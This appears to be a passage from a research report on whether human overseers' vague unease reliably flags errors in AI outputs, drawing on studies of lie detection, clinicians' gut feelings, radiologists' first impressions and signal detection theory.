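People judging whether a stranger is lying are in much the same position as an overseer judging an unfamiliar claim, because they did not produce the statement and usually do not know the truth. They are poor at telling lies from truths. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception after All?* (Street and Vadillo, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2.

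The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues have argued that people unconsciously make accurate judgments about who is lying, which conscious thought could spoil. In their 2014 study, participants watched videos of two suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. When asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories while pictures of the suspects flashed up too briefly to see. They were slightly faster when the hidden picture matched the word, for instance when the liar's face came before "deceitful".

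Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, reanalysed the data. Participants were on average 4.4 milliseconds faster when the picture and word matched, but a single participant's response times typically varied by about 147 milliseconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a d′ of 0.03. The difference was statistically significant because the study collected so many responses. When Franz and von Luxburg used response times to guess whether the picture and word matched on each trial, two methods were right 50.6% and 49.3% of the time. A cut-off chosen with hindsight for each participant was right only 54% of the time.

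Any small trace that a larger EEG study might find would have the same problem. More participants would make the average difference easier to detect, but would not make the signal from one overseer reading one sentence any clearer. Repeated readings could help if the same trace appeared each time, but an overseer asked to reread a sentence many times would presumably start looking for a mistake.

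In 2016, ten Brinke and two colleagues extended their theory, proposing that people detect lies unconsciously because openly accusing someone has bad social consequences. Part of their evidence was a study in which people felt less comfortable and more suspicious when a friend was lying than when the friend was truthful, yet did no better than chance when asked whether the friend was lying. But Street and Vadillo point out that the researchers who ran that study had attributed the result to the rating scales, because the scale for explicit judgments was less sensitive than the one for feelings. An overseer's feelings might likewise seem to track errors better than their judgments do, merely because the overseer rates feelings on a finer scale but can only accept or reject outputs.

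Street and Vadillo also object that some of the studies cited for the theory did not test lie detection. In one, dogs ignored a person who pointed to the wrong food container, but they had already seen where the food was. The theory has no testable definition of "unconscious", and some of its predictions conflict. For example, it predicts that people detect lies better when accusing someone has milder consequences, but some findings cited in its support are that people do better when the harm to the relationship seems especially great.

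Attempts to help people use unconscious knowledge have not worked reliably either. An earlier study reported that people judged lies better without consciously thinking about them first. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, tried to reproduce this in two experiments with a total of 226 people. They found no significant difference between judging immediately, after conscious thought, and after a period meant to allow unconscious thought. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, concludes that disciplined, effortful thought generally detects lies better than intuition does. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, ask whether it is too soon to give up, since some studies found an advantage for indirect or unconscious methods. But they acknowledge that the results are inconsistent and that nobody knows what would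 produce the advantage.

### Knowing the right answer

People seem most likely to react to an error without noticing it when they know the right answer or meant to do the right thing. A typist intends to press a particular key, and someone who reads about Moses and the ark knows that the ark was Noah's. A stranger watching a suspect lie has no such knowledge to compare the lie with.

In some studies, the error-related negativity (ERN), the brain's early response to one's own mistakes, was as large after unreported errors as after reported ones. It seems to depend on knowing the right answer. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, note that the main theories of the ERN all require the brain to represent the correct response in some way. They repeated the hidden-target task described earlier, this time asking people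 to report their errors. Most participants could do so using the rule against copying the distractors, but these errors produced no ERN. Similarly, an overseer who senses that a figure is impossible, without knowing the correct figure, would need to know something that rules it out.

Readers miss many errors that contradict facts they know, and the evidence that they register these missed errors is mixed. Still, a programmer who skims past a wrong command in a familiar language is more likely to feel some unease than one who has never used the language. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhu and colleagues' experiment with many more errors and asking participants afterwards what each picture had shown. If knowledge matters, any trace of missed hallucinations should appear mainly for those that contradicted something the participant remembered correctly.

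## What do the hunches of doctors and nurses show?

A family doctor examining a feverish child is in much the same position as an overseer checking an AI's output. Both are judging something they did not produce, and most of the cases they see turn out to be harmless. Sometimes the doctor decides that a child has only a cold but still feels that something is wrong. Within days the child either recovers or becomes seriously ill, so researchers can check the feeling against the outcome. They have hardly ever done this with unease about AI. The comparison is imperfect because training makes a language model's errors look plausible, and nothing comparable disguises an infection.

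### Sick children in Flanders

In 2004, doctors in Flanders, Belgium, recorded the symptoms of 3,890 children and teenagers with an acute illness. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed these records. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor noted whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and also noted any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers later established which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis.

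The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of them had a serious infection. The 3,369 children correspond to the outputs an overseer accepts.

| | Gut feeling | No gut feeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infection | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No serious infection | 44 | 3,319 | 3,363 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about 33% of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The overall odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, and multiplying them by 25.5 gives odds of about 1 to 22 when a doctor had the feeling. The risk was therefore about 0.2% overall, just over 4% with the feeling and about 0.1% without it. If the doctors had acted on every gut feeling, they could have caught two of the six infections, with 44 false alarms. The AUROC2 calculated from this table is only 0.66 because the doctors had no gut feeling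 about four of the six children with a serious infection.

This result depends on two children. The likelihood ratio would have been about 13 if only one of them had worried the doctor, and about 38 if a third child had too. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0, which puts the risk after a gut feeling between about 1.4% and 13%. Even a risk of about 1.4% would be a useful warning, but the study provides very little evidence about what share of missed infections a doctor's hunches would catch.

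Doctors also referred children to hospital more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra tests there may have revealed infections that would otherwise have been missed. Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the feeling was about as informative among children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill and had not initially referred.

The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when parents said that the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Convulsions, rapid breathing, weight loss and a child who did not laugh also made the feeling more likely, while temperature made no difference. But the researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother, which may explain some of the parents' influence. All the recorded features together accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feeling.

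The same signs did not always produce a gut feeling. One child with pneumonia was inconsolable, did not laugh and was short of breath, but the doctor had no gut feeling and diagnosed a respiratory infection. Two other children with pneumonia were also inconsolable and did not laugh, and their doctors were worried. Diarrhoea made a gut feeling less likely, although it can be a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors wrongly find diarrhoea reassuring, their hunches may reflect that mistake.

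Experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate than junior doctors'. However, only 21 of the 3,890 children in the study had a serious infection, far too few to rule out a difference in accuracy. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the cues behind the feeling in their explicit assessment. An overseer whose hunches become rarer may likewise have learned to name the faults behind them.

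### Weaker results in England and Riga

Two later studies found that gut feelings were much less informative. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) studied children in England with a cough and a respiratory infection who saw a family doctor or nurse. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied children with a fever in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. The table compares their results with those for the Flemish children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill.

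| | Flanders | England | Riga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,369 | 8,377 | 162 |
| Outcome | Serious infection | Hospital admission within 30 days | Serious bacterial infection |
| Children with the outcome | 6 | 78 | 46 |
| Gut feeling, among those with the outcome | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Gut feeling, among the others | 1.3% | 20% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio | 25.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Share of gut feelings followed by the outcome | 4% | 2% | 55% |

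When doctors in Riga had a gut feeling that a child had a serious infection, they were right more than half the time, compared with one time in 23 in Flanders. The Riga rate was higher because serious infections were so common in the sample there. Gut feelings were much worse at distinguishing children with serious infections from the rest in Riga than in Flanders.

In England, clinicians' gut feelings seem to have mostly reflected signs they had already noticed. They heard crackles in the chests of 53% of the children they had a gut feeling about, but only 10% of the others. Once Turnbull and colleagues allowed for signs such as wheezing, and for other factors such as the child's age, the feeling no longer significantly predicted admission. Unease like this might still help an overseer who had no list of warning signs, but it would add little for one who already had a list.

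Turnbull and colleagues also looked for the kind of feeling recorded in Flanders, one that contradicts the clinician's assessment. They found 242 children whom the clinician had rated as only mildly ill despite a gut feeling that something was wrong. The odds ratio for admission was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 4.13. The Flemish counts give an odds ratio of about 38, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Pneumonia accounted for 12 of the 21 serious infections in the full Flemish sample but only 1% of the English discharge diagnoses, which included croup and other illnesses that a doctor might reasonably not fear.

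Treatment could also have made the gut feeling look less accurate than it was. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the others. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, some correct hunches would look like false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because other research suggests that antibiotics do little to prevent such admissions.

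Urbane and colleagues' figures from Riga show that gut feeling was predictive, although they describe it as "not significantly predictive". The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 1.9 to 5.1, which excludes 1, the ratio for a feeling that carries no information. Paediatricians' hunches had a higher ratio than trainees' (4.9 against 2.4), but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The study did not record doctors' explicit verdicts, so it cannot show whether gut feeling adds anything to them. The hospital's doctors had found the distinction between a clinical impression and a gut feeling confusing. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling was right, the doctor had also ticked a standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath.

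The Riga doctors also reported whether they felt reassured, which is different from having no gut feeling of danger. Of the 46 children they felt reassured about, two (4%) had a serious bacterial infection, compared with 28% of the whole sample. Researchers who study overseers could ask about reassurance too, since it might help people decide which outputs they can safely check less.

Urbane and colleagues suggest that the feeling was weaker in Riga partly because the doctors had usually never met the child and so didn't know what was normal for them. Parents do know this. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?* describes a study by Erin Mills and colleagues in which staff at a Melbourne emergency department routinely asked parents that question. The answers covered 24,239 visits. When parents said yes, the odds that the child would need intensive care were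 4.04 times as high, or 1.72 times after the researchers allowed for vital signs and other factors. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* quotes only the larger figure. Among children with both a worried parent and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first in 19% of cases, typically by about seven hours. By analogy, someone who has used an AI system for months may notice a change that a newly hired expert would miss. But in Riga, parents' belief that the illness was different from earlier ones had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

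### Nurses' worry

Hospital early warning systems often include a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help when other signs do not show that a patient is getting worse, according to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025). The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* reports that nurses often describe worry before vital signs change. But all the evidence it found was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than they felt.

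Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by having nurses on four hospital wards record their worry as they worked. The nurses rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the rating if their worry changed, across 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. The chance rose to 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a 4. The likelihood ratios were 17.8 and 40.4, compared with the Flemish figure of 25.5, and they are based on 76 transfers rather than six infections.

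These scores measure something broader than vague unease. Nurses gave a 2 or more when they believed the patient was deteriorating, which is a first-order judgment, and they may have had excellent reasons for it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they cannot separate intuition from analysis. Nurses gave a 0 or a 1 to patients they did not think were deteriorating, and comparing the outcomes of patients scored 0 with those scored 1 would come closer to testing unease.

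The nurses could also have helped make their own predictions come true. When their worry rose to 3 or 4, they nearly always called a doctor or another clinician, who might then have arranged a transfer. The reviewers' verdicts are therefore a useful second check. Without knowing the scores, the reviewers examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration and confirmed the suspicion in 77% of them. The rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the others. Because the reviewers examined only these cases, the percentages don't show how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

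Nurses' worry can rest on good evidence that they cannot at first describe. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not say how they did it, but researchers identified a range of cues by questioning them closely about particular cases. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. A company could interview its overseers in the same way about outputs that rightly made them uneasy.

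It might also be possible to detect worry without asking about it. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Software could similarly record how long overseers spend on an output or how often they return to it, though they might linger only because the output is hard to read.

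### Radiologists' first impression

Experienced radiologists can often tell that a mammogram is abnormal after a fraction of a second. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reviews two studies in which Karla Evans and colleagues measured this ability using d′, a measure of sensitivity on which 0 is chance. In the first, radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal mammograms with a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds. Novices could not do it. After half a second, the radiologists could detect abnormalities but did no better than chance when asked to click on them. In the second study, radiologists detected abnormalities with a d′ of 1.16 but again failed to locate them.

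Evans and colleagues concluded that the first glance gives a general impression of abnormality without a location. This would closely resemble an overseer's sense that something is off somewhere in a report. Carrigan and colleagues are sceptical because a click just outside the edge of a tumour counted as a miss, some correct detections must have been lucky guesses, and failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. They showed 160 mammograms to 12 experienced readers and found that many of the apparently wrong clicks contained rough information about where the mass was. The radiologists may have known roughly where to look, but not precisely enough for their clicks to count as correct.

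Evans and colleagues got a result that is harder to explain away when they showed radiologists only the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other one. The images contained no tumour, but the radiologists still distinguished them from images of healthy women with a d′ of 0.59, which would mean classifying about 62% of an even mix correctly. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Other radiologists had reported these images as normal, and some contained no visible sign of cancer, but the first impressions still carried information.

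The impression probably comes from the texture of the whole image. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* shows that a computer can predict it from measurements of the entire mammogram, which suggests that radiologists respond to consistent cues, even if they could not name them. However, the radiologists had to judge the mammogram itself after only a glimpse. An overseer usually has time to read the output carefully, and the experiments do not show whether a first impression would add anything to a careful reading.

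### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes among people such as firefighters, agreed that intuition is a form of recognition. They concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain consistent cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A nurse's sense that a baby is ill can meet both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a share price cannot, because a public cue that predicted the price would already have changed it.

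Overseers of AI sometimes have regular cues. A programmer who reviews a lot of generated code may learn to recognise the kind of function call that a model tends to invent. But other errors may leave no trace in the text. A wrong dose in a medical summary can look just like a right one, and only someone who knows the drug or checks the record could notice the mistake. The cues can also change, because while sepsis will look much the same next year, a company may replace its model several times by then, and phrasing that used to accompany invented facts may no longer indicate an error or may disappear.

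Feedback is probably the bigger obstacle. A programmer who accepts faulty code may see it fail within minutes, but someone who approves summaries of legal documents may never hear about the errors they missed. They may not learn about their false alarms either, because nobody has much reason to investigate a rejected summary. Turnbull and colleagues similarly say that doctors' intuition depends on the quality of their feedback as well as the amount of their experience. Kahneman and Klein note that people also tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Overseers may therefore get less practice than one would expect from their hours.

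Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected the patients he had suspected. An overseer who sends every suspicious output to an editor could be misled in a similar but milder way if the editor always changes something, because the overseer may take each change as proof that the suspicion was right.

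Overseers will also have fewer errors to learn from as models improve. Van den Bruel similarly said in a University of Oxford statement that vaccination has made serious infections so rare that doctors have less experience of them than they used to. An employer could give overseers more practice by planting known errors among the outputs and telling them afterwards which ones they had missed. This would help only if the planted errors resembled the real ones.

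A strong feeling is no substitute for this kind of record. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, and that confidence is an unreliable guide. They also warn that expertise is usually uneven. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at sensing fraud. An overseer who reliably notices changes in a model's tone may have no sense for wrong figures, so an employer would need to check the two kinds of hunch separately.

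## What happens to the feeling when the task exceeds the overseer's competence?

Doctors and nurses train for the cases they judge, while an overseer may have to check something they barely understand, such as a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Unease might still warn them, since people can sometimes sense a fault they cannot name. But if right and wrong outputs look alike to them, they may have nothing to base the feeling on.

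The relevant competence is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which d′ measures. It differs from the ability to produce the output. Someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line, and someone who writes good code may miss faults in other people's code.

### The standard prediction

Signal detection theory predicts exactly how unease should fade as d′ falls. In the standard model, which Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, set out, a person bases the verdict and the confidence in it on the same piece of evidence. Suppose an overseer sees equally many right and wrong outputs, and the evidence of error varies equally for both. The cut-off for rejecting an output lies halfway between the two averages, so the overseer leans neither way. Confidence is the distance between the evidence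 and the cut-off, so the overseer is most uneasy about close calls. It follows that:

AUROC2 = [Φ(d′/√2) − p²] / [2p(1 − p)]

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Accuracy, p, is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it equals Φ(d′/2). AUROC2 is still the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

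The formula comes from pairing every wrong output with every right one. The wrong output gives more evidence of error in a share Φ(d′/√2) of the pairs. The √2 appears because the evidence from both outputs varies. In a share p² of the pairs, the overseer rejects the wrong output and accepts the right one. The wrong output always gives more evidence in these pairs, because it is above the cut-off and the right one is below. Subtracting p² from Φ(d′/√2) therefore gives the share of pairs in which the wrong output gives more evidence but both outputs receive the same verdict.

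The overseer accepts both outputs or rejects both in 2p(1 − p) of all pairs, and one of the two verdicts is then a mistake. If the wrong output gives more evidence of error, the overseer is less confident in accepting it or more confident in rejecting it, so in both cases the right verdict carries more confidence. AUROC2 is therefore the share of these same-verdict pairs in which the wrong output gives more evidence. With a d′ of 1, 2p(1 − p) is 0.427 and AUROC2 is (0.760 − 0.478) / 0.427, or 0.66. Because the set-up is symmetrical, the result is the same for acceptances alone, rejections alone and all verdicts together.

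The table shows predictions calculated from the model, not observed data. The last column assumes that the overseer is uneasy about 10% of the outputs they rightly accept.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Wrongly accepted outputs that cause unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 66% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 39% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 10% |

Unease gradually becomes a less reliable sign of error as tasks get harder, with no obvious point at which it stops working. It is also least useful when the overseer accepts the most wrong outputs. An overseer with a d′ of 3 accepts only 7% of wrong outputs and is uneasy about two thirds of those. An overseer with a d′ of 0.5 accepts 40% of wrong outputs and is uneasy about one in seven of those, hardly more than the one in ten for sound outputs.

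People without expertise may already be near the bottom of this table when they check AI answers. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated language models' answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with a d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, the formula gives an AUROC2 of only 0.55 to 0.57.

Real unease could do better or worse than the formula predicts, because the evidence may improve or fade between the verdict and the feeling. An overseer who keeps thinking after accepting an output might therefore do better than predicted, but only if they understand enough to learn something from further thought.

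### Confidence in easy and hard cases

AUROC2 falls as cases get harder because people's confidence in right and wrong verdicts converges. In the model above, when d′ is 3, right verdicts lie on average 1.64 units from the cut-off and wrong verdicts only 0.44. An easy case usually gives strong evidence for the right verdict, so when the evidence misleads, it tends to mislead only slightly. As d′ falls, right verdicts move closer to the cut-off and wrong ones move away from it, until both average 0.80 at chance. People should therefore feel less sure of a wrong verdict on an easy case than on a hard one.

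In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs found in two experiments that as the cases got easier, people's confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. In the first experiment, five people heard a stream of clicks in each ear and judged which was faster, across 22,427 trials in total. The rates ranged from 50 clicks a second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. In the second, 27 people judged which of two countries had the larger population. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* reports the same pattern in 28 people who judged the direction of moving dots.

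When the clicks came equally fast in both ears, participants could only guess. Yet they rated their confidence at about 3 on average, on a five-point scale where 1 meant a random guess. Sanders and colleagues show that this need not be overconfidence. Even at equal rates, one stream will seem faster by chance, and the listener cannot distinguish this from a real difference. If real differences of every size, from none to very obvious, are equally common, an ideal listener's confidence on a trial with no difference is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%.

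By analogy, an overseer who can judge most outputs may feel moderately confident about the occasional one that exceeds their competence. They might judge such outputs correctly only half the time and still feel no alarm.

Sanders and colleagues suggest that the feeling of confidence comes from a mental calculation of the probability of being right. Adler and Ma reply in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* that the experiment could not establish whether people calculate confidence this way. The pattern in the ratings still stands, but the explanation matters for predicting what happens in new situations, because a rule of thumb that works for clicks might fail on legal summaries.

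The other objection is more relevant to overseers. In *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) point out that people can often tell how hard a case is. A driver in heavy rain may be unsure whether a traffic light is red or green partly because they know the rain is obscuring it. In simulations of an ideal observer with a reliable sense of difficulty, confidence rose as cases got easier, even for wrong answers, and fell to nearly 50% on impossible cases. The 75% figure also depends on the mix of cases, and simulations with only a few levels of difficulty gave other values.

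An overseer usually sees some signs of difficulty, such as unfamiliar notation or terms they would have to look up, so they may feel uneasy about every output on a subject they don't know. This unease is justified, and in the simulations a reliable sense of difficulty made confidence a better guide to accuracy. But the improvement came from telling hard cases from easy ones, so that sense would not help among cases that are all equally far beyond the overseer's competence.

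### Blind insight

If the standard model is correct, people who perform at chance cannot tell which of their answers are right. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) reported an exception. They analysed eight experiments with a total of 450 student volunteers. The students first memorised strings of letters for what they thought was a test of short-term memory. The researchers then told them that the strings had followed a complex set of rules, and showed them 60 or 64 new strings, half of which followed the same rules. The students judged whether each new string followed the rules and rated their confidence from 50 (a coin toss) to 100 (certainty).

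Scott and colleagues wanted to study only the students who could not do the task, but some people with low scores will have had bad luck on the test and may have real ability. *Regressive research* examines this problem in studies of unconscious learning, where researchers often select people who seem unaware of what they have learned. To guard against it, Scott and colleagues selected students based on the first three quarters of their answers and analysed only the last quarter. They had first tried selecting based on the first half, but those students went on to do better than chance.

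The 33 students in the final selection had an average d′ of −0.06 in the last quarter. They were right 50% of the time when they had some confidence in an answer, compared with 42% when they said they were guessing. The link between confidence and accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.028) and about as strong as among 165 students who could do the task.

The effect is small in practical terms. By a rough estimate from the group averages, students called an answer a guess about 1.2 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which gives an AUROC2 of about 0.54. Scott and colleagues also report an average meta-d′ of 1.10, which suggests a much larger effect but may be unreliable. Each student contributed only 15 or 16 answers to the analysis, and Barrett and colleagues warn that meta-d′ becomes unstable when the rates used to calculate it are extreme, as they easily are with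 so few answers.

Scott and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. If students had reported no confidence because they noticed they had pressed the wrong key, their confident answers should have been right at least 58% of the time, mirroring the 42% for guesses, but they were right less often. Simulations made it unlikely that unequal variation in the evidence, or a cut-off that shifted from string to string, caused the result. A little undetected skill would not explain it either, because someone with slight skill should be right at least half the time even when guessing.

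The researchers suggest that some form of unconscious error monitoring lowered the students' confidence when they were wrong. If so, the students had information about the rules that they failed to use in their answers. Because 58% of their answers were wrong, they could even have beaten chance by reversing every guess. But they had a chance to learn from examples of correct strings, so blind insight gives no reason to expect useful unease from an overseer who has had no contact with the subject.

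*Learning and Recognition of a Non-conscious Sequence of Events* (Rosenthal, Andrews and colleagues, 2016) later reported a larger effect in a memory task. Eighteen people watched targets appear in a repeating sequence of positions. The researchers showed each target to only one eye, so participants could tell whether it was on the left or the right but not which of four positions it occupied. After 15 to 20 minutes, participants tried to tell the old sequence from new ones that looked the same to them. Their d′ was 0.03, essentially chance, but their confidence gave an AUROC2 of 0.63. Here too, participants had been exposed to the material, and the researchers think they had learned the sequence without being aware of it.

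Evidence from perception gives less support to the idea that insight can outlast skill. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015), nine people judged the tilt of faint striped patches flashed between masking patterns. Each trial had two intervals, one of which contained no patch, and participants bet on which of their two judgments was more likely to be right. Their bets became better than chance at about the same point as their tilt judgments did. This fits the standard prediction, although Peters and Lau were looking for skill without insight rather than the reverse. They note that blind insight had not been reported in perception.

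The review *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes an experiment by Charles and colleagues in which people detected their own errors better than chance even when the stimulus was subliminal. But people can respond correctly to things they are not aware of seeing, so this doesn't show insight without skill. None of these other experiments used the grammar task. The result from 33 students only just reached significance and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

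### Questions that mislead most people

The standard prediction can also fail in a more dangerous way. An overseer's evidence can be systematically misleading, so that wrong outputs look better than right ones and unease tracks error worse than chance. The formula gives an AUROC2 of 0.50, or chance, when the overseer has no relevant evidence, but misleading evidence makes d′ negative. At a d′ of −1 the formula gives 0.34, as far below chance as the score for a d′ of 1 is above it.

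According to the psychologist Asher Koriat's consensuality principle, people are more confident when they give the answer that most people would give, whether or not it is correct. The popular answer to a general-knowledge question is usually right, so confidence appears to track accuracy. But Koriat found that when the popular answer was wrong, people were more confident if they gave it than if they gave the correct one. For example, someone asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra may confidently choose Sydney because it is more famous, while someone who chooses Canberra may do so hesitantly.

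In Koriat's explanation, people call to mind a few considerations from a stock they largely share with others. They choose the answer that most of these considerations support, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of the stock supports the wrong answer and that each person thinks of three considerations. About 78% of people will then choose the wrong answer. All three considerations will agree for 44% of those people, but for only 12.5% of the people who choose the right answer. If people feel sure when all three agree and uneasy otherwise, AUROC2 is 0.34. If 70% of the stock supports the right answer instead, AUROC2 is 0.66.

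An average over many questions can hide the reversal. If four fifths of the questions in this example are straightforward and one fifth are misleading, the overall AUROC2 is 0.57. An employer who saw only that figure would conclude that the person's unease was slightly informative, and would not learn that the relationship between unease and error was reversed on the misleading questions.

Koriat studied people's confidence in their own answers, but their feelings could mislead them in the same way when they judge an AI's. If an overseer compares an output with whatever comes to mind, a popular misconception would fit well and its correction would not, so the overseer would feel more uneasy about the correct output.

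Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* describes a growing number of experimental manipulations that make people more confident without making them more accurate, and sometimes make them less accurate. But such a manipulation may raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would leave AUROC2 unchanged rather than reverse the feeling.

A misleading question doesn't always reverse the feeling. In studies by Gangemi and colleagues, most students got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, but they reported more unease than those who got it right. The difference may be that the students knew enough arithmetic to sense a conflict, whereas someone who has never heard of Canberra knows nothing that conflicts with the answer "Sydney". If so, reversal is most likely when a question is misleading and the person lacks the knowledge that would expose the mistake.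 The studies' different methods may also explain part of the contrast.

### Four possible outcomes

When a task exceeds an overseer's competence, their unease may weaken, disappear, spread to every output or reverse. The table illustrates each outcome with invented figures for outputs that the overseer has accepted. The top row repeats the example of an overseer working within their competence.

| | Uneasy about wrong outputs | Uneasy about right outputs | AUROC2 |
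|---|---|---|---|
| Within competence | 40% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Weaker unease | 20% | 10% | 0.55 |
| No unease | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Unease about everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Reversed unease | 10% | 40% | 0.35 |

The standard model predicts weaker unease when the overseer retains a little skill, but this is hard to distinguish from unease that carries no information. Even with 100 wrong and 100 right outputs, chance alone could move the score of 0.55 by about 0.05 in either direction.

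An overseer who feels no unease may not realise that the task is beyond them. This feels the same to them as checking a run of correct outputs. The listeners who gave middling ratings to identical click streams are a less extreme case, but their ratings show that people can be guessing without feeling that they are.

Unease about every output has the same AUROC2 as no unease, but it is much more useful because the overseer can take it as a sign that they need help. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar subjects together can also make such an overseer look more perceptive than they are. Suppose an overseer accepts 900 outputs on a familiar subject, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 on an unfamiliar one, of which 40% are wrong. If they are uneasy about all 100 unfamiliar outputs and none of the others, AUROC2 is 0.70 across all 1,000 outputs. But the overseer can't tell which of the unfamiliar outputs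 are wrong, and AUROC2 within each subject is 0.50.

People can have this kind of general suspicion without any insight into particular cases. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* describes experiments in which people reported whether they had seen a striped pattern while they were imagining one. Imagining the pattern influenced their reports, but they showed no insight into this in their confidence ratings on individual trials. When the researchers asked afterwards whether imagining the pattern had affected what they saw, 24 of 51 participants thought it had, 19 were unsure and eight thought it had not. The question itself may have suggested the idea to some participants, but they may also have known that they were unreliable without knowing on which trials.

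Reversed unease is the most harmful outcome for an overseer who trusts the feeling, because it directs their attention away from the errors. It is also the hardest to suspect, because the overseer still feels uneasy about some outputs and comfortable with others, as a competent overseer does. An overseer who is uneasy about everything knows that something is wrong.

The same person may experience all four outcomes on different subjects. An employer could tell them apart by having an expert check a sample of outputs on each subject, then calculating the person's average unease and AUROC2 separately for each one. The average distinguishes feeling no unease from feeling uneasy about everything. An AUROC2 clearly below 0.50 indicates a reversal, in which the person tends to be more uneasy about correct outputs than wrong ones.

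### A correct answer that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft notes on emergency patients, and a manager without medical training checks them. A blood test shows that a patient having a severe asthma attack has a normal carbon dioxide level. One draft warns that the normal level is a danger sign, while another calls it reassuring.

The warning is correct. People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood. A normal level during a severe attack suggests that the patient is becoming exhausted and no longer moving enough air. The manager doesn't know this and assumes that a normal test result is good news, so the correct note looks like a mistake to them and the wrong one looks fine. An emergency doctor would probably have the opposite reaction, perhaps before working out why.

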